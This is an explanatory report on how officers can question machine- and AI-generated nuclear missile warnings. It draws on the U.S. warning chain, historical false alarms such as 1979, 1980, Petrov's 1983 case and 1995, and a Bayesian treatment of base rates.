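# How Officers Can Challenge AI-Generated Nuclear Warnings and Assessments

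## How a missile warning reaches leaders, and who can question it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that warn a nuclear-armed country's leaders of an attack, support their decisions and transmit their orders. A missile warning is a report that sensors have detected a launch that may threaten the defended territory. An assessment is a judgment about what detected events or intelligence mean, such as whether an attack is under way. Missile warning allows the least time of any part of NC3. Sensors and computers generate the warning, and a person then has minutes to decide whether to believe it.

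Militaries are adding machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples, to missile warning and to the intelligence work behind assessments. An officer may therefore have to judge whether a program has correctly identified a heat signal as a missile, or correctly summarized what an adversary is preparing, without having seen the evidence the program used.

Most of the public evidence on how officers judge missile warnings is American. The main foreign case is the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, when the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. The American system is a poor guide to those of other nuclear states. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) found that NC3 varies dramatically among nuclear states in scale, doctrine and civilian oversight.

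### From a heat signal to a report

A detailed public account of the American warning chain comes from Strategic Instruction 534-16, which U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command responsible for the country's nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director reviews the 111 pages in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation). Hayes says STRATCOM may have since replaced the instruction and modernized much of the equipment, but he thinks the basic design still holds.

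Under the instruction, warning has three parts. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion against a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. If background noise looks enough like a launch, the sensor system or its operator may release a notification. Discrimination means using the event's location and direction to determine whether a launch threatens U.S. interests. Notification means sending the result to command centers, by computer link or by voice, including who, what, when and where.

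Each part has its own rate of false reports, which STRATCOM can adjust, but the drafters concede that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated." A more sensitive detector misses fewer launches but reports sunlight as missiles more often. For short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for earlier ones, a policy they call "assured" warning. For attacks on North America, the information must instead be "unambiguous." The same infrared satellites and ground station serve both purposes. Hayes doubts that anyone can meet the stricter standard, and calls designing around unambiguous information "likely often misleading if not delusional."

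By Hayes's figures, crews at the satellite control base in Colorado detect between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, and in recent wars hundreds have flown in a day.

### Two sensors that fail differently

Infrared satellites usually provide the first sign of a launch by detecting the heat of a burning rocket motor. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) says this happens within minutes of liftoff. Ground-based radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile during the middle of its flight.

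Comparing infrared and radar data is the main safeguard in the warning chain. Officials call this dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles." Something that causes a false reading in one sensor will probably not cause one in the other. Natural phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can imitate a missile's infrared signature, but a patch of glare has no solid body for a radar to track. Radars also make mistakes, for instance over old rocket bodies falling out of orbit. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two U.S. senators who investigated the system, called dual phenomenology a "fundamental and critical design feature" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

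How strictly the rule applies is less clear. Saltini and colleagues write that the system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. *Defensive Watch*, an Air Force officer's 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a looser rule, under which no significant action is taken until a second source confirms the threat, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence." The 1980 Senate report fits the looser version, since duty officers routinely opened formal discussions over satellite readings alone. Dual phenomenology seems to restrict when commanders can act but allows them to begin discussions earlier.

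This check also depends on both sensors covering the area in question. Under SI 534-16, a sensor system counts as green when it covers 75 percent or more of its threat area. A system rated green can therefore leave up to a quarter of that area uncovered, and the lack of a radar detection there doesn't show whether the satellite was wrong. An officer who wants to use the second sensor as grounds for doubt has to know whether it covers the area.

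### The conferences and the commander's judgment

When a reading might indicate a threat, the command posts confer. Hart and Goldwater describe the procedure as it stood in 1980, which had three conferences, each with more senior participants than the last.

A missile display conference brought together the duty officers of four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint U.S.-Canadian command; the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate site in Maryland. It ended when NORAD's commander judged that all the available data showed either a threat to North America or no threat. If a threat remained possible, a threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and ordered first steps to help forces survive.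 A missile attack conference brought in the president.

Conferences were much rarer at each higher level. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences, about four a day, and 78 more to evaluate a possible threat. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. Over those eighteen months they held four threat assessment conferences, and as of October 1980 nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. So no president had practiced rejecting a warning under real conditions, though officers at the bottom of the chain had done it many times.

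The names have changed since. SI 534-16 has a National Event Conference and a National Threat Conference, and the main product of the discussion is now a formal grade from the commander. DeGering (2016), in *What is NORAD’s Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*, printed the grades for a neighboring problem, cyber attack on the U.S. military:

- YES: a verified attack has occurred, is occurring or is imminent.
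- CONCERN: an attack may be in progress or imminent, and the situation is still under assessment.
- NO: no verified attack has occurred or is in progress.
- PENDING: there is too little information to assess, and a judgment will follow.

These are the cyber criteria, and the missile criteria may be worded differently. But SI 534-16 has a line about missile events and detonations "assessed as YES," which suggests the same scale. The first three definitions begin with "in the judgment of" the commander, so the grade is formally a person's opinion, not a computer's. None of the four definitions includes a probability, so a commander who is barely convinced and one who is certain would both report YES.

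In the 1985 account, the operator of a Pave Paws radar, the type that watches for submarine-launched missiles, is lower in the warning chain and sends "his or her confidence in the validity of the report" along with the data.

### Where the minutes go

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact. Declassified histories in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) give Cold War warning times of 25 to 30 minutes from infrared satellites, about 15 minutes from the northern radars, and three to seven minutes for missiles launched from submarines off the North American coast.

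Satellites report an ICBM attack almost at once, but radar confirmation arrives with perhaps 15 minutes left, or 15 to 25 by DeGering's estimate for the northern radars. Waiting for the second sensor can use up half the flight. The conference comes next, and then someone must reach the president and explain the warning. In a 1979 false alarm, NORAD officials took three minutes to recognize and correct the error, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and that was a fast case.

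The president would then have only minutes to decide. Bruce Blair, a Princeton specialist and former launch control officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most 10 minutes. In his memoir, former defense secretary Robert Gates wrote that Jimmy Carter's national security adviser understood in 1979 that the president would have three to seven minutes. A launch order then takes minutes to transmit, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, notes that a president cannot take it back afterwards if the alarm proves false.

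The same timeline hardly works for a missile launched from a submarine close to shore. Radar gives three to seven minutes of warning, which by Gates's account is the time the president has to decide, so none is left for a conference or a briefing. Satellites detect such a launch sooner than the old coastal radars did, which adds a little time. But the first missiles to land might also destroy radars and command posts, so the senators expected the whole system to work only briefly.

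All these figures are rough, several are decades old, and they come from different generations of equipment. The deadline applies only if leaders choose to keep the option of launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land.

### Who can raise a doubt

The first people able to question a warning are the crews at the sensors. In the United States these are mostly Space Force units working under a U.S. Space Force (2022) directive. For the part of the system that reports short-range missiles, SI 534-16 requires an operator in peacetime to take two separate actions to release a report, as a guard against slips. In a crisis the site commander may cut that to one, which removes the check when a false report could do the most damage.

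The penalties also favor releasing a report. An operator who releases a false report has to send a cancellation and announce it by voice. Failing to release a missile event that meets the criteria counts as a "mission failure." Under these rules, an operator who is unsure will release the report. That is sensible for a crew whose reports other people will check, but it means that people further up the chain have to do the serious questioning.

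Staff at the Missile Warning Center decide whether data on such launches are real or false, and must pass on a worst case along with anything they know to be wrong. For North America, a missile and space section at NORAD correlates the reports and advises the commander. The command director on duty has the most direct means of questioning a warning. In the 1985 account, this officer contacts sensor sites around the world as soon as a launch appears, then tells the conference whether it threatens North America. These calls can reveal things no display shows, such as a crew member's distrust of the reading or a radar that was being serviced.

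In 1980, duty officers at the other command posts could independently check only some of the warning data. Data from the satellites and the Pave Paws radars went directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD's computers, so each post could compare the two versions. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other posts. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether one command should both judge that an attack was under way and manage the response. They found no one who opposed separating these roles, and they recommended doing so.

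NORAD's commander gives the official assessment to the president and to the Canadian prime minister. If a regional commander cannot make an assessment, STRATCOM's commander takes over. Senior advisers join late and work from other people's conclusions, but they can ask what the evidence is, and they can wait. In November 1979 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told of a Soviet launch and waited for a second call to confirm it before telephoning President Carter. According to Robert Gates's account, quoted by the National Security Archive, Brzezinski was told in the second call that 2,200 missiles had been launched in an all-out attack. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems were not reporting any launches. The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and so has the most power to act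 on doubts about a warning. But the president is also in the weakest position to form those doubts, because everything the president hears has already passed through the sensor crews, the warning center and the commander.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would stop a false alert from getting out of control. He meant people who could read the data for themselves.

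### Two kinds of AI output

AI can enter this chain in two places, and they leave very different amounts of time for a challenge.

During detection and discrimination, software classifies a heat source or radar track as a missile or something else. Anyone who doubts the result has minutes at most to question it. Analysts also spend hours or days using imagery, intercepts and reports to assess what an adversary is doing or intends. This intelligence assessment reaches leaders before any launch and affects how they interpret one. An officer who has spent two days hearing that an attack is likely will find an ambiguous infrared reading more convincing.

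Governments keep the details classified, so little information is public. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) gives a summary, and Saltini and colleagues describe the automation already in place.

| Function | Public status, late 2026 | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated detection and tracking of launches | In use | Agahi |
| Algorithms that merge sensor feeds and characterize a threat | In use | Saltini and colleagues |
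| Machine-learning software to weed out false missile tracks | In development by Northrop Grumman in 2024 | Agahi |
| Software to link satellite, radar and intelligence data | Plans announced in September 2026 | Agahi |
| AI comparison of a launch's infrared signature with known missiles | Proposed | Agahi |
| AI detection of faulty sensors from unusual readings | Proposed | Agahi |

The two entries marked "in use" describe automation, which may or may not involve machine learning. The satellite system of 1980 already compared infrared readings with those from earlier Soviet launches, so the signature proposal is only partly new. It would add a model that has learned the comparison from data, and an operator may find the basis for its output harder to inspect than a stored template.

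The planned linking software from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit falls between the two kinds of output. It would perform data fusion, combining reports from several sensors or sources into one track or judgment. Fusion saves time, but it can also hide from an officer whether the satellite and the radar agreed independently, which dual phenomenology is meant to establish.

The U.S. military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify potential targets in its 2026 war against Iran, according to Agahi. That campaign was conventional, and the evidence that AI is used in nuclear assessments is indirect. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be "central" to modernizing NC3, including data processing and decision support. Saltini and colleagues conclude that integration is probably under way, but say they have "connected the dots" from unclassified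 documents.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The defense authorization law for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Both commitments can be met even if the person in the loop has no other information to check the AI's output against.

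### What a challenge requires

A machine output is contestable if a person can find grounds to reject or confirm it in the time available, and if that person's judgment affects the decision.

The definition includes confirming warnings because rejecting a true one is also a failure, and possibly a catastrophic one. Cortino and Murphy describe the governing rule of American NC3 as "always/never," meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off by accident or without that order. A staff that learned to dismiss every odd reading would handle a real attack badly, even if it did well on false alarms. Hart and Goldwater praised the officers of 1980 but asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. An adversary who knew how officers reject false alarms might supply such data on purpose.

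An officer needs four things to contest an output. The first is the data behind it. For a warning, that means the infrared reading or radar track, and for an intelligence assessment, the original images and reports. With this data, an officer can check whether any sensor detected anything.

Provenance is the record of which data, processing steps, software versions and people produced the output. It would show whether a launch report came from a live sensor or a training file, and whether three intelligence reports that seem to agree all rely on one informant.

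The output also has to show the officer how uncertain it is, by giving a probability and some evidence that such probabilities have matched events in the past. From a YES alone, a president can't tell a strong case from a marginal one.

Alternative hypotheses, the other explanations of the same evidence, come last. A bright infrared source might be an attack, a test, a space launch, sunlight or a broken component. The radar should show something different five minutes later in each case, so an officer with the list knows what to look for.

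Officers in the existing chain already convey some of this in speech and by custom, as when the radar operator states a level of confidence and the command director calls the sites. Much less of it reaches leaders. Even well-founded doubts are of little use unless officers have a way to report them up the chain. If the missile scale matches the cyber one, CONCERN and PENDING are the two grades that let a commander report doubt without having to declare that there is no attack.

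## What officers used to reject past false alarms

Five alarms between 1979 and 1995 give some idea of how officers have decided that a warning was false. Three were American, and declassified memos record them almost minute by minute. Historians know the other two, one Soviet and one Russian, mainly from what participants said afterwards, so the details are less certain.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

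On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon showed a Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

The missiles on the displays came from a software test. According to the U.S. Space Force, staff at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado had scheduled a test of new warning software, using a simulated world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated data still reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion because test software had somehow moved into the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

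*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a false warning that showed the signatures of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, which earlier false warnings had lacked. Engineers had built the scenario to resemble a real war, so an officer who judged the warning only by whether it looked like one would have believed it.

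Officers could, however, compare the display with the sensor data. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memo included in Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, a packet from William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. Officials at SAC headquarters and the Pentagon received sensor data directly, and within 60 seconds they noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to notice them after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. Brown added that the satellites and radars were operating normally, which officers needed to know because a broken sensor would also have detected nothing.

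Brown wrote that the conference judged the threat spurious in less than six minutes, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO the same figure. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no strategic attack was under way. The figures probably differ because the first marks the conference's shared conclusion and the second marks NORAD's formal one. The first missiles from submarines near the coast could have landed within either time.

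By then, ten fighters had taken off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post (NEACP), the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off without the president. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. Kimball (2019), however, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more accurate because he wrote it within two weeks of the false alarm and Carter could check it, though Brown also had reason to reassure him.

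A record of where the data came from would have ended the alarm sooner, as two later mistakes suggest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes tests on 5 and 6 March 1980 in which simulated data again entered the system as real. On 5 March, a radar computer that was not yet in service matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March, someone set a switch incorrectly at a satellite ground station in Australia. Before the second test, NORAD had notified every user 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights in its command center and opened a telephone line to all users. Everyone concerned knew at once what had happened. NORAD held a routine conference in each case, and no forces reacted.

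### March 1980: real missiles and an uncertain target

The alarm a week later involved real missiles, which Soviet forces launched from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. The launches were not unusual, but one produced an odd "threat fan," the spread of places where a missile might come down. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

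The Pentagon's command center opened a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. Washington time on 14 March. Odom was on the line within a minute. Five minutes after the conference began, the officers ended it, having determined that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. (Odom wrote of two missile tracks, while Hart and Goldwater counted four launches.)

The sensors had detected real missiles, and the doubt was about where they were going. Neither account mentions a broken component. Early in a flight, the sensors have recorded only a few positions, which are consistent with many impact points, and each further minute of tracking rules some out. Brown (1980) noted in *False Missile Alerts*, a memo to Carter, that Soviet test missiles generally flew in directions that made them unthreatening, so duty officers dismissed them quickly. In March, the projected direction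 appeared threatening, so the officers had to keep tracking.

SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference opened, and NEACP began to roll down the taxiway as the conference started. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided calling the conference, but after listening in, he judged their decision prudent.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD used to constantly send messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a 46-cent integrated circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 might become 002 or 200.

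The circuit was in a multiplexer, a device that formatted NORAD's results as messages after the main computers had analyzed them. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed correct, but NORAD had no display of what it was sending to anyone else. Its staff could therefore truthfully say they saw no attack while SAC's screens showed hundreds of missiles.

A hint had come on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command center in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

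Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together the longer alarm of 3 June from the Senate report and declassified papers. One of these was a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, which supplies many of the minutes. In Eastern time, the night went roughly as follows:

- 2:25 a.m.: SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch.
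- 2:27: SAC's duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- 2:28: NORAD gave an all clear. SAC's screen had emptied, and the crews soon shut down their engines but stayed aboard.
- 2:31: SAC's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs.
- 2:37: The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.
- 2:39: The Pentagon's duty officer opened a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards 220 ICBMs appeared, all of which had supposedly landed already.
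- 2:40: NORAD assessed the information as false.
- 2:49: The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference.
- 2:51: The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.
- 2:54: NORAD issued a formal NO.
- 2:57: The conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

The accounts differ in places. For example, only Hart and Goldwater mention SAC's first telephone call, and they say the Pacific plane left after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) returned to the Pentagon, NEACP taxied into position for takeoff and held there.

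Officers told Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They rejected the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens did not progress as they would in a missile launch, and the posts were receiving different numbers from one another. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, explains that duty officers could quickly compare the sensor readings with the computer output because both were on the same boards. Brown wrote that the officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

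Even so, they took 32 minutes from the first false reading to end the conference, about as long as an ICBM takes to arrive. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the duty officer called the higher conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous." He sees no reason for officers already convinced the warning was false to have opened even the first conference, and he thinks they followed their checklists because no checklist let them declare that they did not trust the machine. The timeline supports him, since NORAD had rejected the warning three times in some form before its formal NO, and the alarm had grown in the meantime.

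On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to find it by running its computers in the same configuration. A software fix meant to catch the error missed it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's six and the alternate center's 2,020. SAC again sent crews to start their engines, although everyone had seen the system fail three days earlier. This time NORAD reported almost immediately that it had no confidence in the displays, and the display conference lasted about two minutes. SAC still stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first false reading.

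The chip is probably the right explanation, but some details remain unexplained. Podvig points out that stray 2s do not account for the six missiles or the 9,000. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive.

The fixes changed both equipment and procedures. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and changed their format so that a line check no longer resembled an attack. The command posts kept open a secure telephone line that they could use to overrule a false computer display. SAC's duty officer had previously been instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Under the new procedure, SAC had to wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it.

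The famous call to Brzezinski may also have taken place in June 1980. In his memoir, Gates attributes it to exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave in 2012. Kimball places it at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm well, as does the figure of 2,200 missiles, which is close to the numbers on SAC's screen that night. If Kimball is right, a false count was still moving up toward the president while the duty officers who had rejected it were holding their conferences.

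### September 1983: Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, reported that an American ICBM was heading for the country. It then reported four more. Petrov, the duty officer at the system's bunker near Moscow, was a lieutenant colonel and engineer.

He had to decide in the first minutes of the supposed flight, since his superiors would want an answer long before it ended. He had little to check the alarm against. It had come from the satellites, and Soviet ground radars could not see over the horizon, so they could not confirm or refute a launch in North America until the missiles were well on their way.

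He later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He had been taught to expect a massive American first strike, but the alarm showed only five missiles. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Global Issues, 2019) quotes him as saying, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and the alarm had passed through about 30 layers of verification faster than he thought plausible. After several minutes, the radars had still found nothing.

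These reasons vary in strength. The radar silence was weak evidence at first because the radars would also have been silent early in a real attack. It became stronger only once the missiles should have been visible to them. Distrust of a new system is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a true warning. The small number of missiles was the strongest clue because it conflicted with what he had learned about American plans. It was also the easiest to defeat, since an attacker might have fired a few missiles first to destroy command posts. The simulated raid on NORAD's screens in 1979 would also have looked large enough to pass this test.

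Petrov rejected the alarm without knowing what had caused it. Investigators later concluded that sunlight on high clouds above North Dakota had lined up with the satellites' long, looping orbits in a rare way, and Oko's computers had classified the light as missile launches. Engineers corrected the error by cross-checking against a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above a fixed point on the equator.

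Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. In some, he waited for confirmation and passed nothing on, while in others he reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. Podvig, who specializes in Russian nuclear forces, says the computer sent such alarms up the chain automatically. If so, Petrov could not have kept the warning from his superiors, and his contribution was to call them and insist that it was wrong.

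Analysts disagree more broadly about how much depended on Petrov's call. Bruce Blair argued that Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if they had received a report that an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig counts at least three levels of command above Petrov's that would have assessed the warning. He adds that Soviet forces planned to absorb a first strike and would not have launched before nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar point in 2006, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. It said that neither Russia nor the United States would consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a warning from a single system. But Podvig's argument rests on how the Soviet Union had organized its forces, and it makes it hard to sustain the claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war. Blair's argument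 still carries some weight, because a confirmed warning might have pushed frightened leaders toward other dangerous steps.

Petrov's treatment afterwards was mixed, and it would not have taught other officers that contradicting the computer was rewarded. By his account, General Yuri Votintsev first praised him and promised a reward, but superiors then reprimanded him for not keeping the war diary during the alarm. He got no reward, and he thought this was because honoring him would have meant punishing the influential people responsible for the system's faults. The army moved him to a less sensitive post. He retired early, though he said nobody forced him out, and he suffered a nervous breakdown. Votintsev said that the army had duly noted Petrov's correct actions.

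Petrov compared the alarm with what he knew about how an attack should look, how new the system was and which other sensors should respond. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the popular version, that he had "a gut feeling that something was off," but the feeling was based on these comparisons. He was still uncertain, and said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. He credited his civilian training and said that colleagues with purely military training would have reported a launch. That suggests an officer's judgment depends on what he knows before the alarm. Intuition alone would be a bad safeguard, since another officer's intuition might have led him to believe the alarm.

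### January 1995: a research rocket off Norway

On 25 January 1995, a large research rocket rose from the Norwegian coast. According to Global Issues, it looked on Russian radars like the start of an American nuclear attack. The radar crews thought it resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. President Boris Yeltsin said the launch led him to activate Russia's mobile nuclear command system.

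As in March 1980, the sensors had detected a real rocket, and the difficulty was knowing its purpose. A missile from a submarine in nearby waters would have left Russian leaders only minutes to respond. By the usual account, Norway had notified Moscow weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who kept tracking the rocket until its path led away from Russia. Officers had used the same kind of record to reject the test-data errors of March 1980 within minutes. Public evidence on who decided what, and when, is much thinner than for the American cases.

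### Which checks settled the alarms

Officers rejected the 1979 and June 1980 alarms by checking sensor data directly. In both cases, the fault was in NORAD's computers or communications, and officers at other posts could see satellite and radar readings that had not passed through the faulty part. Their case was stronger because neither the infrared satellites nor the radars had detected an attack. If SAC had received only the data NORAD had processed, its officers would have had to rely on NORAD's assurance by telephone that its own messages were wrong.

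Sensors can also give false warnings. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that on 3 October 1979 one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. If called, staff at the radar site would have confirmed the false warning in good faith, so officers needed another sensor or more time.

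Further tracking resolved the March 1980 alarm and apparently the 1995 one. Petrov rejected his alarm mainly because he spotted an inconsistency, and inconsistency also helped officers in June 1980, when their screens disagreed with one another. Such disagreements became less available as a clue after one of the repairs that followed the June alarm. Brown reported that the backup computer would give every command center the same information, which removes a source of confusion but also means that an error would look identical everywhere, as it did in 1979. An AI system that merges sensor reports into one consistent picture would have the same drawback. Podvig adds that if the screen in June had shown an assessment from a sophisticated algorithm, a call to NORAD might have settled nothing, because NORAD might not have known how the algorithm arrived at it.

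Officers did not reject any of the five alarms on political context alone. Context may have made the American warnings easier to doubt. Scott Sagan of Stanford, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarizes, argued that the same false alerts could have gone worse amid serious tension with Moscow or during Soviet missile tests. In 1983, Petrov rejected the warning even though the context made it easier to believe. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and Blair described the Soviet system as geared to expect an attack.

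In all four cases with a public record of the response, forces or command systems had begun to react before officers finished rejecting the alarm. Petrov's case is not among the four because it is unclear what the levels above him did that night. The steps were reversible, but an adversary might have seen them. In 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers could detect an American alert and start a chain reaction, and one official would say only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

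The five cases show which of the four requirements for contesting an output the officers had at the time, but not how much to believe a warning before anyone checks it.

| Case | Sensor data | Provenance | Stated uncertainty | Other explanations | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Available within about a minute | Missing: officers did not know that test data had entered the display | None reported | Computer error, inferred from the silent sensors | Working satellites and radars that had detected nothing |
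| March 1980 | Available as live missile tracks | Known: a familiar launch site | Shown as a wide fan of possible impact points | Soviet training launch | Five more minutes of tracking |
| June 1980 | Available on the same boards as the false numbers | Missing: NORAD could not see what it was sending | None reported | Malfunction, suggested by erratic and conflicting numbers | Silent sensors and screens that disagreed |
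| September 1983 | Limited to the satellite system at first | Partial: Petrov knew the system was new | Many layers of verification, which he distrusted | Malfunction; the sunlight explanation came later | Too few missiles, then no radar confirmation |
| January 1995 | Available as a radar track | Missing: Norway's notice did not reach the crews | Not public | Research rocket, explained in the undelivered notice | Apparently, a path leading away from Russia |

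## How far a warning should be believed

Even a very good sensor can produce alarms that are nearly always false if the event it is built to detect almost never happens. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so every warning of such an attack has been wrong, even when the equipment was working properly. An officer judging a new warning has to consider both how good the sensor is and the base rate, which is how often the events that could trigger a warning are real attacks.

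### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an attack are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 1 in a million means odds of almost exactly 1 in a million. The rule is:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

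The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the warning arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if an attack is real than if it is not. An officer multiplies the two to get the posterior odds, which are the odds of an attack given the warning.

Governments do not publish the real figures, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose satellites report 99% of real attacks, but also report an attack in 1 of every 10,000 other events, such as sunlight on clouds or a test launch. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900. Suppose also that in calm times 1 event in a million is an attack. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 0.0099, so the chance that the alarm is real is about 1%.

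Counting cases gives the same answer, though it seems low for such an accurate sensor. Out of 100 million events, 100 would be attacks, and the satellites would report 99 of them. They would also report about 10,000 of the harmless events, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real.

Now suppose that in a crisis 1 event in 1,000 is an attack. The same alarm from the same satellites is then about 91% likely to be real. The probability is higher only because the officer thought an attack was more likely before the alarm.

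Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. The table starts with the satellite alarm and adds one radar result to it.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of the radar result | Chance of attack, calm | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | none yet | 1% | 91% |
| An independent radar confirms | 100 | 50% | 99.9% |
| A radar that shares software with the satellites confirms | 2 | 2% | 95% |
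| A working radar detects nothing | 0.05 | 0.05% | 33% |

Radar confirmation justifies a factor of 100 here only if the radar and the satellites would go wrong for different reasons. If the same software processes data from both, a single fault can produce both reports, and in calm times the confirmation barely changes the estimate.

The last row assumes a radar that misses 5% of attacks and stays silent in 99% of non-attacks. Its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 divided by 0.99, which cuts the odds of an attack to about a twentieth of their previous value. In the crisis case, this lowers the probability of an attack from 91% to about 33%, which is still far too high to ignore.

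A radar's silence is weaker evidence against an attack if the radar might have missed the missile. If the horizon still blocks the radar's view, it would be silent whether or not there was an attack, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change. If the radar covers only three quarters of the area an attack might cross, the minimum for a green rating under STRATCOM's instruction, its silence lowers the crisis figure only to about 74%.

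Other features of a warning, such as the number of missiles it reports, have likelihood ratios too. Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles because a malfunction was much more likely than an American first strike to produce so small a number.

### How many warnings reached each conference

American figures allow a rough check on the example. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, includes NORAD's yearly counts of conferences for 1977 to 1983. Over those seven years, officers held 17,796 routine missile display conferences, another 999 to evaluate possible threats, six threat assessment conferences, and no missile attack conferences. Hayes reprints the table and says that no equivalent data for recent years are public.

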